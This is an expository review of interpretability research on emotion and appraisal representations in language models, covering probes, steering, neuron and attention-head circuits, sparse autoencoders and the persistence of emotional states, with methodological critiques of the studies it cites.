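In the training data, events with high other-agency often made people angry. A probe for other-agency can therefore learn a direction that partly means "anger", and adding that direction would produce more anger answers even if the model never represented who was to blame. This would show that the direction causally affects the output, but not that the model uses blame to infer anger.

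Comparing layers doesn't rule out the possibility that appraisal interventions work by directly adding part of an emotion vector. Tak and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the appraisal and emotion vectors in Llama-3.2-1B. The similarities were plausible throughout, but strongest in the early layers and close to zero in the final one. Appraisal interventions had little effect in the final layers, as one would also expect if they worked this way. In the early layers, where the vectors overlapped most, the interventions gave implausible results, but even adding an emotion vector directly failed to produce that emotion there.

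Tak and colleagues interpret the falling similarity as a sign that appraisals provide a foundation for emotions and then separate from them, but this interpretation has two problems. Their probes could not read appraisals well in the early layers, so the vectors from those layers are the least reliable. Two probe vectors can also be at right angles while their outputs remain closely correlated. For example, if a hidden state consists of two numbers that are always equal, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) always give the same output, even though their cosine similarity is zero.

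A stronger test would use two versions of a story, one in which the woman forgot the envelope and one in which a postal worker threw it away. Researchers would confirm that the model's answer changes from guilt to anger, then rerun the second version while holding the readings along the responsibility directions at their values from the first. If the answer stayed at anger, those directions would not be necessary for the inference. If it changed back to guilt, researchers would repeat the test with the emotion directions removed from the appraisal vectors, to check that they had not just restored the guilt signal.

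The restriction to correctly labelled descriptions is another limitation, because it leaves out most cases where the models confused similar emotions, such as guilt and shame. Even before this restriction, these two labels had only half as many descriptions as the others, according to the appendix. Tak and colleagues also made the appraisal interventions only in Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of their ten models.

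### Appraisals in larger models

Later studies have added evidence that appraisals are readable, but apparently no one has repeated the interventions in a larger model. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reviews research on emotion in language models, including work from 2026, and cites only Tak and colleagues for changing a model's appraisal representations.

*Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) probed three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for 20 appraisals, using 1,400 accounts of consumer experiences whose writers had reported their own appraisals. The paper mainly studies how the models represent trustworthiness, but its probes also covered fairness, certainty, difficulty, and responsibility or control by oneself, others and circumstances. Fairness, certainty, the event's relevance to the writer's goals and the writer's own accountability were among the easiest to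 read in all three models. Difficulty and control by circumstances were harder.

This is encouraging for distinguishing guilt from anger, which depends on who is accountable. But Yeo and colleagues report the best F1 score from any attention head, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so the highest score will be partly due to luck. They also turned the five-point ratings into two classes, counting the midpoint of 3 as high. If 70% of the accounts are rated high on an appraisal, a program that always answers "high" gets an F1 of 0.82. Some of the differences in score between appraisals could therefore reflect how common high ratings were. The study did not test whether changing an appraisal changes a model's answers.

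Models can also have trouble judging accountability when asked about it. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) gave models scenarios in which a person showed one of six emotions, then asked the models to rate appraisals of the situation. All the models linked particular emotions to whether events had helped or hindered the person's goals. Llama 3's ratings of the person's accountability and of others' accountability did not differ significantly between emotions. Those from o3, Gemma and Mistral did, but these models still could not reliably match specific emotions with the right kind of accountability. So even where a probe can read accountability, the model may not use it to tell guilt from anger.

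Changing the text is another way to test for such use, and it also works for models whose hidden states outsiders can't inspect. *CAREBench* (2026) gives a model a scenario and a written explanation of how someone appraised it. The researchers select cases where the person who lived through the event and an outside reader gave opposite ratings on an appraisal, then swap one explanation for the other. They check whether the model's predicted emotions change in the same direction as the human ratings. The paper treats consistent agreement as evidence that a model is sensitive to appraisals, but notes that it doesn't prove causal reasoning. The two explanations may also differ in their emotional wording, which alone could change the prediction.

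Appraisals may also explain differences within a single emotion. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) studied sparse autoencoder features in models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, using data that included event descriptions from enVENT. Grouping texts by their active features split disgust in some models into revulsion at contamination and disapproval of people who broke social norms. Joy sometimes split into enjoyment of an experience or other people's company, and joy at succeeding at something. Sadness was harder to divide, and most of its groups shared a central theme of loss.

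These groups resemble appraisals, since joy at an achievement usually involves personal responsibility and disgust at misconduct involves a judgement about norms. Shu and colleagues identified the groups by reading the texts that activated the features most strongly, and used emotion labels instead of appraisal ratings. The groups could therefore reflect common topics, such as spoiled food and bad behaviour, without the model representing a judgement about either.

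## Neurons, attention heads and sparse features

A direction for guilt or for responsibility shows how hidden states differ, but not which parts of the model cause the difference. The vectors for guilt and sadness could be similar because the same parts produce both emotions, or because separate parts happen to have similar outputs. Researchers can test which explanation is right by finding the parts that produce guilt, switching them off, and checking whether the model still writes about sadness.

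Most searches focus on neurons and attention heads. A layer's feed-forward network contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the hidden state. A layer's attention operation has a few dozen heads, which run in parallel and bring in different information from earlier tokens.

Suppose the guilt direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1, and a neuron's fixed list is (0.3, 0.4). The list's projection on the guilt direction is 0.5, so an activation of 4 moves the hidden state 2 units towards guilt. The list (0.8, −0.6) has a projection of zero, so a neuron with that list adds nothing in the guilt direction however active it is.

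### Finding an emotion circuit

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* uses this arithmetic to find the parts of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that produce anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. GPT-4o-mini wrote 160 everyday scenarios without explicit emotion words, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. The researchers instructed Llama to "Always reply in anger", or in one of the other emotions, and recorded its hidden states at the last token of the prompt. They kept only the cases where the reply had the intended tone. From the hidden states in those cases, they calculated a direction for each emotion at each layer.

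Because the instruction names the emotion, these directions describe how the model prepares to sound angry. Different parts of the model may work out whether a character in a story is angry.

The researchers ranked each neuron by how far it moves the hidden state along the emotion direction:

contribution = activation × (neuron's fixed list · emotion direction)

An attention head has no single fixed list, so the researchers set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how much the projection on the emotion direction fell.

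Switching off the top two to four neurons in every layer sharply reduced the emotion signal. Switching off more, up to 128 per layer, reduced it only a little further, and switching off random neurons had almost no effect. The emotion signal is therefore concentrated in a few neurons, but the test is partly circular because the researchers picked neurons that push along the emotion direction, then measured the effect by projection onto that same direction.

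The control for attention heads was less convincing in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Switching off one random head per layer lowered the emotion score by 128.5, more than switching off the top-ranked head did for five of the six emotions. Switching off top-ranked heads lowered the score more than switching off random ones for every emotion only when the researchers switched off at least four per layer.

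To combine the parts into a circuit, the researchers nudged the hidden state along the emotion direction after each of Llama's 56 attention and feed-forward steps. They measured how far each nudge moved the final hidden state towards the emotion. They then chose 560 neurons and heads per emotion, an average of ten per step, with a minimum for every step and more for the most influential steps.

The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (overlap 0.056) but many attention heads (overlap 0.454). The paper concludes that each emotion has its own neurons but that the emotions share attention pathways. Some of this contrast arises because a layer has far fewer heads than neurons. Two random sets of ten heads from the 24 in a layer would share about four, whereas two random sets of ten neurons from thousands would usually share none.

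### Controlling emotion through the circuit

The researchers then removed the instruction to sound emotional and raised or lowered the activations in the circuit to match the target emotion. They compared the resulting replies with replies from ordinary prompting and from steering with the emotion directions. The table gives the share of replies with the intended tone, averaged over the six emotions.

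| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 98.96% | 91.67% |
| Steering | 91.22% | 32.52% |
| Circuit | 99.65% | 66.18% |

In Llama, the circuit outperformed prompting by about 20 replies out of 2,880. Nearly two-thirds of its lead over steering comes from surprise, which steering produced in 67.71% of replies and the circuit produced in all of them.

In Qwen, the circuit did much better than steering but far worse than prompting, even though the researchers doubled the intervention's strength. The circuit produced disgust every time but anger in only 18% of replies. Sadness appeared in 96% of replies to bad outcomes and 32% of replies to good ones, so the effect depended heavily on context.

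In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, steering Qwen produced anger, sadness, fear and disgust less than 5% of the time. The paper suggests that safety training makes negative emotions harder to elicit from the model. But Qwen sounded angry in 96% of its replies when it was prompted to express anger, so the steering may have failed to reproduce the prompt's effect.

The scoring also makes it hard to tell how specific the circuits are. GPT-4o-mini was given each reply with its target emotion and asked whether the style matched. It never had to choose between emotions, so a reply that sounded equally angry and disgusted could count as a success for both. A stricter judge would rate each reply for every emotion without being given the target. Even then, a test with these six emotions couldn't show whether guilt and shame have different circuits.

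An earlier search for single neurons had mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Have "Emotion Neurons"?* (2025), Jaewook Lee and colleagues looked for neurons associated with particular emotions when models recognise emotion in text. According to Shu and colleagues, Lee's team found such neurons, and those for anger and disgust partly overlapped. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* reports that switching the neurons off had inconsistent or trivial effects, and attributes this to other neurons carrying the same information. Another possible explanation is that the neurons responded to an emotion without contributing to the model's answer.

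### How sparse autoencoders work

Single neurons are also hard to interpret because many of them respond to unrelated things. The same neuron might be active in apologies and legal contracts. Shu and colleagues explain that a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping combinations of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this overlap. It rewrites each hidden state as a small number of active features drawn from a large set. First, an encoder computes an activation for every feature:

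feature activations = ReLU(encoder weights × hidden state + constants)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches those features off. Each feature also has a direction of its own, and a decoder uses these directions to rebuild the hidden state:

rebuilt state = sum of (activation × feature direction) + constants

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make this quantity as small as possible:

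loss = squared difference between the original and rebuilt states + β × sum of activations

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises total activation, with β setting the strength of the penalty. Suppose an autoencoder has features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the hidden state (3, 4) exactly by activating the first feature at 3 and the second at 4, or by activating only the third at 5. The total activation is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours using the third feature alone.

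Training uses no emotion labels, so the features could reveal distinctions that researchers did not think to look for. But an autoencoder has a limited number of features, and it may not learn one for a rare distinction if it can reconstruct most hidden states well without it. If guilt and shame share a feature, the cause may be the autoencoder's size rather than the model. Shu and colleagues, whose autoencoders had about 16,000 or 32,000 features per layer, say that wider ones might capture finer concepts.

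The features also come without labels, so researchers have to decide which ones concern emotion. How they choose affects how fine-grained the results can be.

### Choosing features by words

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, used word lists to choose features. They studied 26 emotion categories in English and Chinese, using existing autoencoders for Gemma and Llama models. For "joy", they took words that people associate with it, such as "joyful" and "joyous", and kept up to ten whose features most resembled those of "joy". The joy set contained every feature that was active for any of these words. They did the same for the other categories and merged the sets.

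The merged English set in Gemma contained 8,249 features, about half of the 16,000 available. It is unlikely that half of the features the autoencoder found at that layer are about emotion, so many in the set probably respond to spelling, grammar or other aspects of the words' meaning.

The researchers then arranged the features of 9,215 English words in three dimensions, all of which correlated with people's ratings of valence and arousal. But their method used the emotion labels to arrange the words, and a label such as "joy" or "anger" already indicates much of a word's valence. With so many words, even a correlation of 0.05 would be statistically significant.

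A better test used ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. The features shared by the two languages predicted valence and arousal about as well as all the features did, and better than features outside both emotion sets. Predictions also worked across languages, though less accurately, which suggests that some of the information is independent of the language. The test doesn't show that the features are specific to emotion, because they might respond to many kinds of words and also predict other ratings well, such as how concrete a word is.

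Wu and colleagues reduced the sets before steering. For fear, they selected 45 of 986 features. They then had the models write sentences around 400 neutral words and used a separate classifier to score six emotions. As they increased the steering strength, the score for the target emotion rose and the other scores generally fell. The classifier had to distribute its score among the emotions, so this is better evidence of specificity than the yes-or-no judgements in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*

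For finer emotions, they give only examples, and not all of these show the intended emotion. In one, a customer has queued for hours and sees the last item sold. Steering towards amusement changed a frustrated reply to "Disappointed, but trying to stay optimistic", which sounds more like hope than amusement.

### Choosing features by their effects

Shu and colleagues selected emotion features using 9,870 texts whose writers had reported one of six emotions. They counted a feature as a fear feature, for example, if setting it to zero lowered the model's score for "fear" much more than its scores for the other emotions. This left an average of 251 features per model.

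Fear relied on an average of about 34 features, while disgust relied on about 72, each roughly a quarter as strong as a fear feature. Disgust and anger also shared more features than any other pair of emotions. When the researchers copied the activations of disgust features from one text into another, the model often answered "anger". The shared features therefore help explain why the model confuses the two emotions, which its answers alone could not do. But Shu and colleagues point out that people who report disgust are often angry as well, so some of the overlap may be correct.

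They also found signs of a pathway through the model. Switching off an emotion's features at one layer lowered that emotion's score, and restoring the next set of features recovered 73% to 105% of the loss for fear and 51% to 75% for disgust. The earlier features therefore seem to work largely through the later ones.

Shu and colleagues also used the features to improve the models' answers. They learned one multiplier for each selected feature, which raised average F1 on new texts from 0.60 to 0.70. The gain remained after they removed texts with telltale words and balanced the labels. On these texts, adjusting the features worked better than steering with emotion vectors in all seven models. On a separate dataset called EmoEvent, however, emotion vectors worked better in five models and equally well in a sixth. The features still explained the confusion between disgust and anger better than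 emotion vectors did.

### Whether features are finer than emotion words

A set of thousands of features may describe emotion no more finely than a list of 26 words, because much of its detail may have nothing to do with emotion. Wu and colleagues' method also can't discover an emotion that their list leaves out, because it builds every set from a word on the list. Shu and colleagues' main selection has the same limit, since it is based on effects on six emotion words. They also found subtypes of joy and disgust, which are the best evidence so far of finer emotional distinctions, although differences in topic could explain them.

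*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) uses emotion words more loosely. It compares eight emotional texts, on themes such as grief, love and betrayal, with eight neutral ones. The paper reports 310 features at layer 22 that were active only for emotional text. Cosine similarity was 0.82 between love and betrayal, and 0.92 to 0.93 among hope, joy and awe. According to the paper, the resulting vector can represent blends and states that match none of the eight categories.

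A vector of 310 numbers can take many values without those values corresponding to different affective states. With only eight texts for eight emotions, the difference between the vectors for love and betrayal could also come from the subject or style of the two texts.

A feature is finer than the word "guilt" only if it distinguishes between texts that people describe with that word. It might be active for guilt about a forgotten envelope but not for guilt about outliving a friend. Researchers would need to find the same difference in new texts with other topics and wording. They could then switch the feature off and see whether the model still describes guilt but no longer has the character offer to make amends. None of these studies ran such a test.

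### From basic emotions to "hopeful"

Another way to go beyond basic emotions is to find a general mechanism and check that it also applies to finer-grained emotions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, using models that process images as well as text. They mainly studied Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, which has 36 layers.

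Researchers paired emotional images with edited copies from which an image generator had removed every sign of emotion. The model was given an image and a neutral sentence, such as one about finding a piece of paper in a pocket, and had to continue the story. It wrote a story of relief when the image was happy and one of loneliness when the image was sad.

To trace the emotion, they copied hidden states from the run with the emotional image into the run with the neutral one, separately for the image tokens, the tokens of the written request and the last token. In the early layers, the image tokens had the largest effect, raising the rate of the intended emotion by 15.0%. The request tokens had the largest effect in the next group of layers (16.2%), and the last token had the largest effect in the late layers (17.3%).

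A separate analysis of attention heads compared four basic emotions. The heads that mattered for the emotion signal at layer 19 differed between emotions, though sadness, anger and fear shared some. By the final layer, the important heads were largely the same for all four. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers emotions through specialised heads and expresses them through general ones.

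They then repeated the copying experiment for "hopeful", counting how often the model produced that word:

| Tokens changed | Early layers | Early-middle layers | Middle-late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| Request | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Last | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.036 |

As you read down the columns, the largest value moves from the image to the request to the last token, just as it did for basic emotions. Zhang and colleagues say this shows their mechanism "universally holds" for finer emotions. If the numbers were noise, the largest values would fall in these three places about once in 27 tries, so the result is weak evidence for their claim.

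The rows fit less well. Changing the request should matter most in the early-middle layers, but its largest value, 0.032, is in the middle-late layers. For basic emotions, the request's influence had already declined by those layers.

The differences are also tiny. In the early-middle layers, the value for the request is 0.003 higher than for the last token. If the values are shares of replies, that is three more replies per thousand. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of replies, a margin of error or the frequency of "hopeful" without any change. Their main analysis used 250 pairs of images, and 0.003 of 250 replies would be less than one reply. Reliably distinguishing 0.027 from 0.024 would take about 43,000 independent replies for each.

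Even a precise result would not support the full claim. The experiment with "hopeful" changed groups of tokens, not individual heads, so it didn't test whether specialised heads give way to general ones. The word is also a poor measure of hope, since a cheerful story may include it in passing and a story about hope may never use it. A result for one word in one model can't establish that a mechanism is universal, and Zhang and colleagues say that their method may not capture mixed or subtle states such as bittersweetness.

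### States without a human name

All of these searches begin with human words or with texts that people chose as emotional. Even with a list as long as Sofroniew and colleagues' 171 words, a vector built from stories about desperation will be named "desperate". The vector might also respond when a model has failed at a task several times and has few options left. Human desperation usually involves distress and often impairs judgement. If the model's state involves neither, the name could mislead people about what the state does.

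No word list covers every human state. Wu and colleagues mention the German word *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no simple English equivalent. A model could combine information in ways that no human language has a word for, particularly in situations that people never face.

But human concepts are a sensible place to start, because language models learn from human writing. Someone who claims that a model has an unfamiliar state also has to show that it isn't a familiar one in an unusual setting. For "desperate", researchers could compare stories about desperate people with programming tasks that can't be completed and contain no emotional language. If the same features are active and have the same effects in both, the human name is reasonable. If the "desperate" vector combines two sets of features, one active only in the stories and the other only in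 the tasks, each set may need its own name.

It's also unclear when an unnamed state would count as affective. A model represents many things that no one would call an emotion, such as the length of its answer. A plausible candidate would have to resemble affect in some other way, for example by marking situations as good or bad and influencing many kinds of behaviour at once. Without a criterion like this, researchers could describe almost any internal signal as a new emotion.

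### Turning hidden states into text

Researchers using sparse autoencoders can avoid word lists if they examine all the features before deciding which ones concern emotion. Each layer has thousands of features, so this is a lot of work, and someone still has to describe each feature. A newer method produces the descriptions automatically.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe hidden states in ordinary text. The main difficulty, as Anthropic's shorter account *natural language autoencoders* explains, is that no one knows in advance what a hidden state represents, so there is no correct description to train on. The researchers therefore used two copies of Claude. One turns a hidden state into a written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden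 state from the explanation alone. A closer match means the explanation preserved more of the original information.

The method has the same basic idea as a sparse autoencoder, but it uses text instead of a list of active features. Text can describe someone who regrets a mistake but is relieved that no one noticed, even if no single word covers both feelings, so the method is promising for mixed feelings and for states without a name.

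Researchers have used the method to investigate unwanted behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic says the explanations helped find the training data responsible. The paper also reports that AI agents with access to the explanations outperformed the baselines in a test of finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

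No published study appears to have applied the method to affective states. The researchers have released their code and trained versions for several open models, which such a study could build on.

Researchers would need to check that the emotion words in an explanation carry information about the hidden state. If the state comes from a text about an apology, the first copy of the model might mention guilt because guilt usually goes with apologies. The second copy might then rebuild the state almost entirely from the word "apology". To test this, researchers could change only the word "guilt" to "shame" in the explanation and rebuild the state again. If "guilt" consistently gives a closer match for texts about guilt, and "shame" does for texts about shame, the method distinguishes the two. If the swap makes no difference, the explanation may sound more precise than the information it preserves.

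## Whose emotion it is, what it is about and how long it lasts

In the story of the forgotten application, an accurate reading of guilt doesn't establish who feels guilty, about what, how strongly, or whether the feeling outlasts a change of subject. Sofroniew and colleagues tested several of these questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using almost identical prompts, so they could trace a change in a reading to one word or number. Few other researchers have run such tests, so most of the evidence comes from one study of one model.

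### Intensity and context

In the simplest test, a user says they took some amount of Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes. The readings for "afraid" and "calm" at the colon before Claude's reply changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. The readings of a vector that only detected frightening words could not have changed this way, because the words stayed the same.

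The test may not measure intensity, because a larger dose in the Tylenol prompts turns a routine remark into an emergency. That changes which emotion fits as well as how strong it should be. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues more broadly that emotion vectors may track situations, which correlate with emotions because people describe situations in emotional language. Danger and fear rise together in the Tylenol prompts, so we cannot tell from the numbers which of the two the vector tracks.

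In the other Tylenol prompt, where a cheerful user asks for more, the reading for "terrified" rose even on the user's words. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute this to the model's assessment of the situation, so a high reading on someone's words doesn't always reflect that person's feelings.

A similar test for guilt would vary only how much the woman's mistake harms her friend, and check that the reading for "guilty" rises more with the harm than the readings for sadness and fear do.

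Three other comparisons used words instead of numbers. In one, a user says that they are or are not feeling a particular emotion. In another, a user's marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, and the rest of the prompt, about an anniversary party, is identical. In the last, 16 prompts give two people different emotions and then mention both people again. The results depended on the layer:

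| Comparison | Early layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol | No systematic difference at the digit that changes | "Terrified" is higher for the larger dose, especially just before the reply |
| Feeling or not feeling an emotion | Similar readings at the emotion word | Near zero with "not", strongly positive without it |
| A marriage going badly or well | A large difference at "hard" or "good", but little in the identical words that follow | "Happy" stays higher in the good version through the identical words |
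| A person mentioned again | A low reading for that person's emotion | That person's emotion rises, while the other person's stays low |

Early layers mostly reflect the emotional tone of the current word, and later layers combine it with the context. The division isn't strict, since early layers already distinguished "feeling" from "not feeling" by the word "now" at the end of the user's statement. At the colon before the reply, only later layers made this distinction.

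The negation result shows that the later readings don't just add up emotional words. It would also be useful to know what happens to the opposite emotion. Someone who says "I'm not happy" usually means more than the absence of happiness, so the "sad" reading should rise as the "happy" reading falls to zero.

In the marriage result, the difference in "happy" peaked at "throwing", the second word of the party sentence, and continued at a low level before growing again at the colon. This looks like a mood that lasts into the next sentence, but the model may instead have been interpreting the party in light of the marriage, because a party means something different to a couple in trouble. Replacing the party sentence with one about something unrelated, such as train times, would help to separate the two explanations.

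### Emotions bound to people and to objects

The prompts with two people are the closest test of whether the model tracks whose emotion it is. When the word "her" referred to a friend described as calm, for example, the reading for "calm" rose in the later layers. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model binds an emotion to a person and retrieves it when the text mentions that person again.

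A model needs to do this to follow the story of the application, in which one woman feels guilty and the other is disappointed. The test was an easy version of the task, though, because the prompts named each emotion and gave each person only one. In most stories, readers have to work out who feels guilty from what people did, and the same person may feel several emotions.

There seems to be no equivalent test of what an emotion is about. Suppose the woman feels guilty about the application and proud of her garden. If the model binds each emotion to its object, mentioning the application later should raise the "guilty" reading, and mentioning the garden should raise the "proud" one. Researchers would then swap the emotions, making her proud of the application and guilty about neglecting the garden, to check that the readings don't come from the words "application" and "garden" themselves.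 Because both feelings belong to her, retrieving emotions by person could not explain the result.

A story-based vector is unlikely to contain the object of the emotion, because averaging over guilt stories on many topics removes most of the information about what any one character felt guilty about. The model may still represent the object in other directions, or in the hidden states of words such as "application", but researchers would have to show how the model connects the object to the emotion.

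### The user's emotion and the reply's emotion

When a user is delighted and Claude responds with delight, a reading of "happy" could describe either of them. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight prompts in which the user's tone should differ from Claude's. In one, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks, is sure they are nothing to worry about, and asks what Claude thinks.

The researchers compared the emotion readings at the full stop near the end of the user's message with those at the colon before the reply, and found a correlation of only 0.11. In all eight cases "loving" rose substantially at the colon, as one would expect if Claude was about to write something caring.

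They then let Claude write 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over them. The readings at the colon predicted this average better than the readings at the user's full stop did. The correlations were r = 0.87 and r = 0.59, which means the readings accounted for 76% and 35% of the variation, respectively.

If these three correlations all came from the same readings, values of 0.11 and 0.87 would limit the third to about 0.59, which is the value reported. Reaching that limit by chance is unlikely, so the researchers may have used different sets of emotions for different comparisons. The correlation of 0.11 is also weak partly because they picked prompts where the two tones should differ. Some of the colon's advantage may come from its position right before the reply. Measuring at the question mark that ends the user's message would show how much position matters.

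### Present and other speakers

To separate the speakers more systematically, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. They built vectors for each speaker's emotion from the hidden states on each speaker's turns. This gave four sets of vectors, which fell into two groups:

| Words measured | Human's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
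|---|---|---|
| Human's turn | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's turn | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two sets of present-speaker vectors were very similar to each other, and so were the two sets of other-speaker vectors. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles. When the model represents whose emotion it is, it seems to distinguish the present speaker from the other speaker more than the Assistant from the human. The vectors were much the same when the researchers replaced the human and the Assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

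Emotions were arranged similarly in both groups. For example, sadness was near grief and far from joy. The model appears to represent the same arrangement twice, in different directions. The story-based vectors were closer to the present-speaker version.

This matters when measuring how long an emotion lasts. Suppose the woman confesses to her friend, and her friend replies. The woman's guilt should appear in the present-speaker direction while she talks and in the other-speaker direction while her friend talks. A researcher who used only the present-speaker direction would see the guilt disappear when her friend started speaking, even if the model still represented it.

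The other-speaker vectors also partly represent the present speaker's reaction. When the researchers added the present-speaker "afraid" vector while Claude was replying to "Hi, Claude.", it wrote "Please, I need help.", but with the other-speaker version it wrote "You're safe." The other-speaker "angry" vector made it apologise. The other-speaker "surprised" vector didn't fit this pattern as clearly, and led Claude to welcome the user to a luxury car dealership.

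The present-speaker vectors most similar to the vector for "the other speaker is angry" were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36. A "guilty" reading could therefore come partly from the other speaker's anger, whether or not the present speaker did anything wrong. The closest matches for "the other speaker is happy" included "disgusted" and "horrified", which are harder to explain as ordinary reactions.

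Across all the emotions, high arousal in one speaker tended to go with lower arousal in the other (r = −0.47), while the two speakers' valence was almost unrelated (r = 0.07). Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may represent people calming each other down. They add that the model that wrote the dialogues may have followed its instructions better when the two emotions made a natural pair, which could create the same pattern.

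None of these vectors belonged specifically to the Assistant, although Sofroniew and colleagues can't rule out Assistant-specific representations they missed. This matters because, as *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains, the fear that a model represents may belong to someone in a story, to the user or to a role the model is playing. Finding the concept of fear therefore doesn't show that the system itself is afraid in any sense. According to the paper, evidence for a system-level emotion would have to track the system's own history and circumstances, and could not be fully explained by human emotion concepts in the training data.

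### The search for a lasting state

People's emotions tend to persist. *SCoPE* (2026), a paper on recognising emotion in conversations, summarises psychological research on "emotional inertia", in which one emotional state influences the next and gradually returns to a baseline. Someone who has just had terrible news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The emotion readings in Claude often changed with the current or upcoming phrase, so the researchers looked for a probe to identify a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the speaker was talking about something else.

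They created conversations that began with a description of how one speaker felt. They trained a single classifier on that speaker's words to choose among 15 emotions, and tested it on the 10% of conversations they had held back. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| Speaker's emotion | What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed | Talks in a way that fits the emotion | 0.713 |
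| Hidden | Displays a different emotion | 0.760 |
| Unexpressed | Talks about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Unexpressed | Writes a story with a different emotion | 0.760 |
| Unexpressed | Discusses someone else's emotion | 0.826 |

The probe did worse when people showed their feelings than when they hid them or discussed someone else's. That would be strange if it detected what people feel, even though the previous result seems to fit a probe for lasting emotions.

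In four of the five conditions, a model wrote the description and the speaker's words together, so the words could contain hints about the emotion despite instructions to avoid them. In the fifth, which used neutral topics, the researchers took existing unemotional dialogues and added only a description at the beginning. Accuracy was much lower in that condition, which suggests that hints in the wording account for much of the success in the other four.

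Even so, 0.386 is nearly six times the rate for guessing, so some information about the opening description probably reached the later words. But the description named the emotion, and that information could be a trace of the word "angry" rather than a representation of an angry speaker.

Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the probe on ordinary documents. The readings were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data.

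The top passages are weaker evidence against the probe than they seem. A probe for unexpressed emotion should respond to some passages that look unemotional, and the reason for the emotion might come much earlier in the document. Peak readings can also mislead for ordinary emotion vectors. Hollowell found that even when a document contained the emotion word, the vector's reading peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. The low readings are harder to explain away. A useful test would run the probe on new conversations by human writers, keeping the speaker's words the same and changing only the opening description.

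### Carrying an emotion forward or looking it up

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest two ways a model could track a lasting emotion without their probe detecting it. The model might represent the emotion nonlinearly, so that no single direction reveals it, or it might leave the information with the earlier words and look it up when needed.

Attention could let a model retrieve an earlier emotion without carrying it through every token in between. For every token, an attention head computes a key, which helps determine how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, the information it passes on to them. The model could store the woman's guilt in the keys and values of the sentence where she finds the envelope. Her guilt would then be absent from the current hidden states while she buys bread in the next paragraph, and the model would retrieve it through attention when her friend phones.

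On this account, an assistant that seems worried throughout a conversation may be representing worry again at each step. Sofroniew and colleagues think it may be wrong to expect persistence from a transformer because, unlike a brain, it can access its earlier text directly through attention. They leave open whether the difference matters in practice.

The results from prompts with two people fit the lookup account, since each person's emotion reappeared when the text mentioned that person. Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is not External Knowledge*, also study how attention gathers emotional evidence. They treat an affective state as something the model infers from a few cues that remain relevant after the topic changes. They use activation patching on pairs of minimally different artificial texts to locate a small number of "affective heads" in each model, then strengthen the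 words those heads already attend to. Such heads could perform the lookup, but finding them doesn't rule out that the model also carries a state forward.

An experiment could distinguish the accounts by blocking the model's attention to the earlier sentences about the envelope from a chosen point in the story onward. If the model had been carrying information about the guilt forward, later words could still get it from the words in between. If later words depend on attending directly to the envelope sentences, the guilt reading should drop sharply when her friend phones. No published study appears to have done this for emotions.

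Developers can also add persistence from outside the model. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave an agent a separate emotional state, updated at each turn. The agent's emotional tone then changed gradually and recovered after a hostile exchange. A version that recalculated its emotion from scratch each turn did not recover in this way. This shows that a simple memory is enough to produce lasting emotional behaviour, but it isn't evidence that a language model has such a memory in its hidden states.

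### An independent test of persistence

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, tested persistence in two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B. Each model answered emotional messages in up to 512 tokens. They then trained a probe to identify the user's original emotion from a hidden state in the reply and that state's position. The seven labels were Ekman's six emotions and neutral.

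The signal weakened as the reply went on but remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly. Disgust also faded much faster than anger, even though the researchers' other probes barely distinguished the two.

This is compatible with the finding that Claude's readings are local, because the two studies measured different things. A local reading shows which emotion is relevant now, whereas Zhang and Zhong asked whether any trace of the user's emotion remained. A reply contains many such traces. If a model spends three paragraphs calming someone down, a reader who sees only the third can probably guess that the user was angry or afraid.

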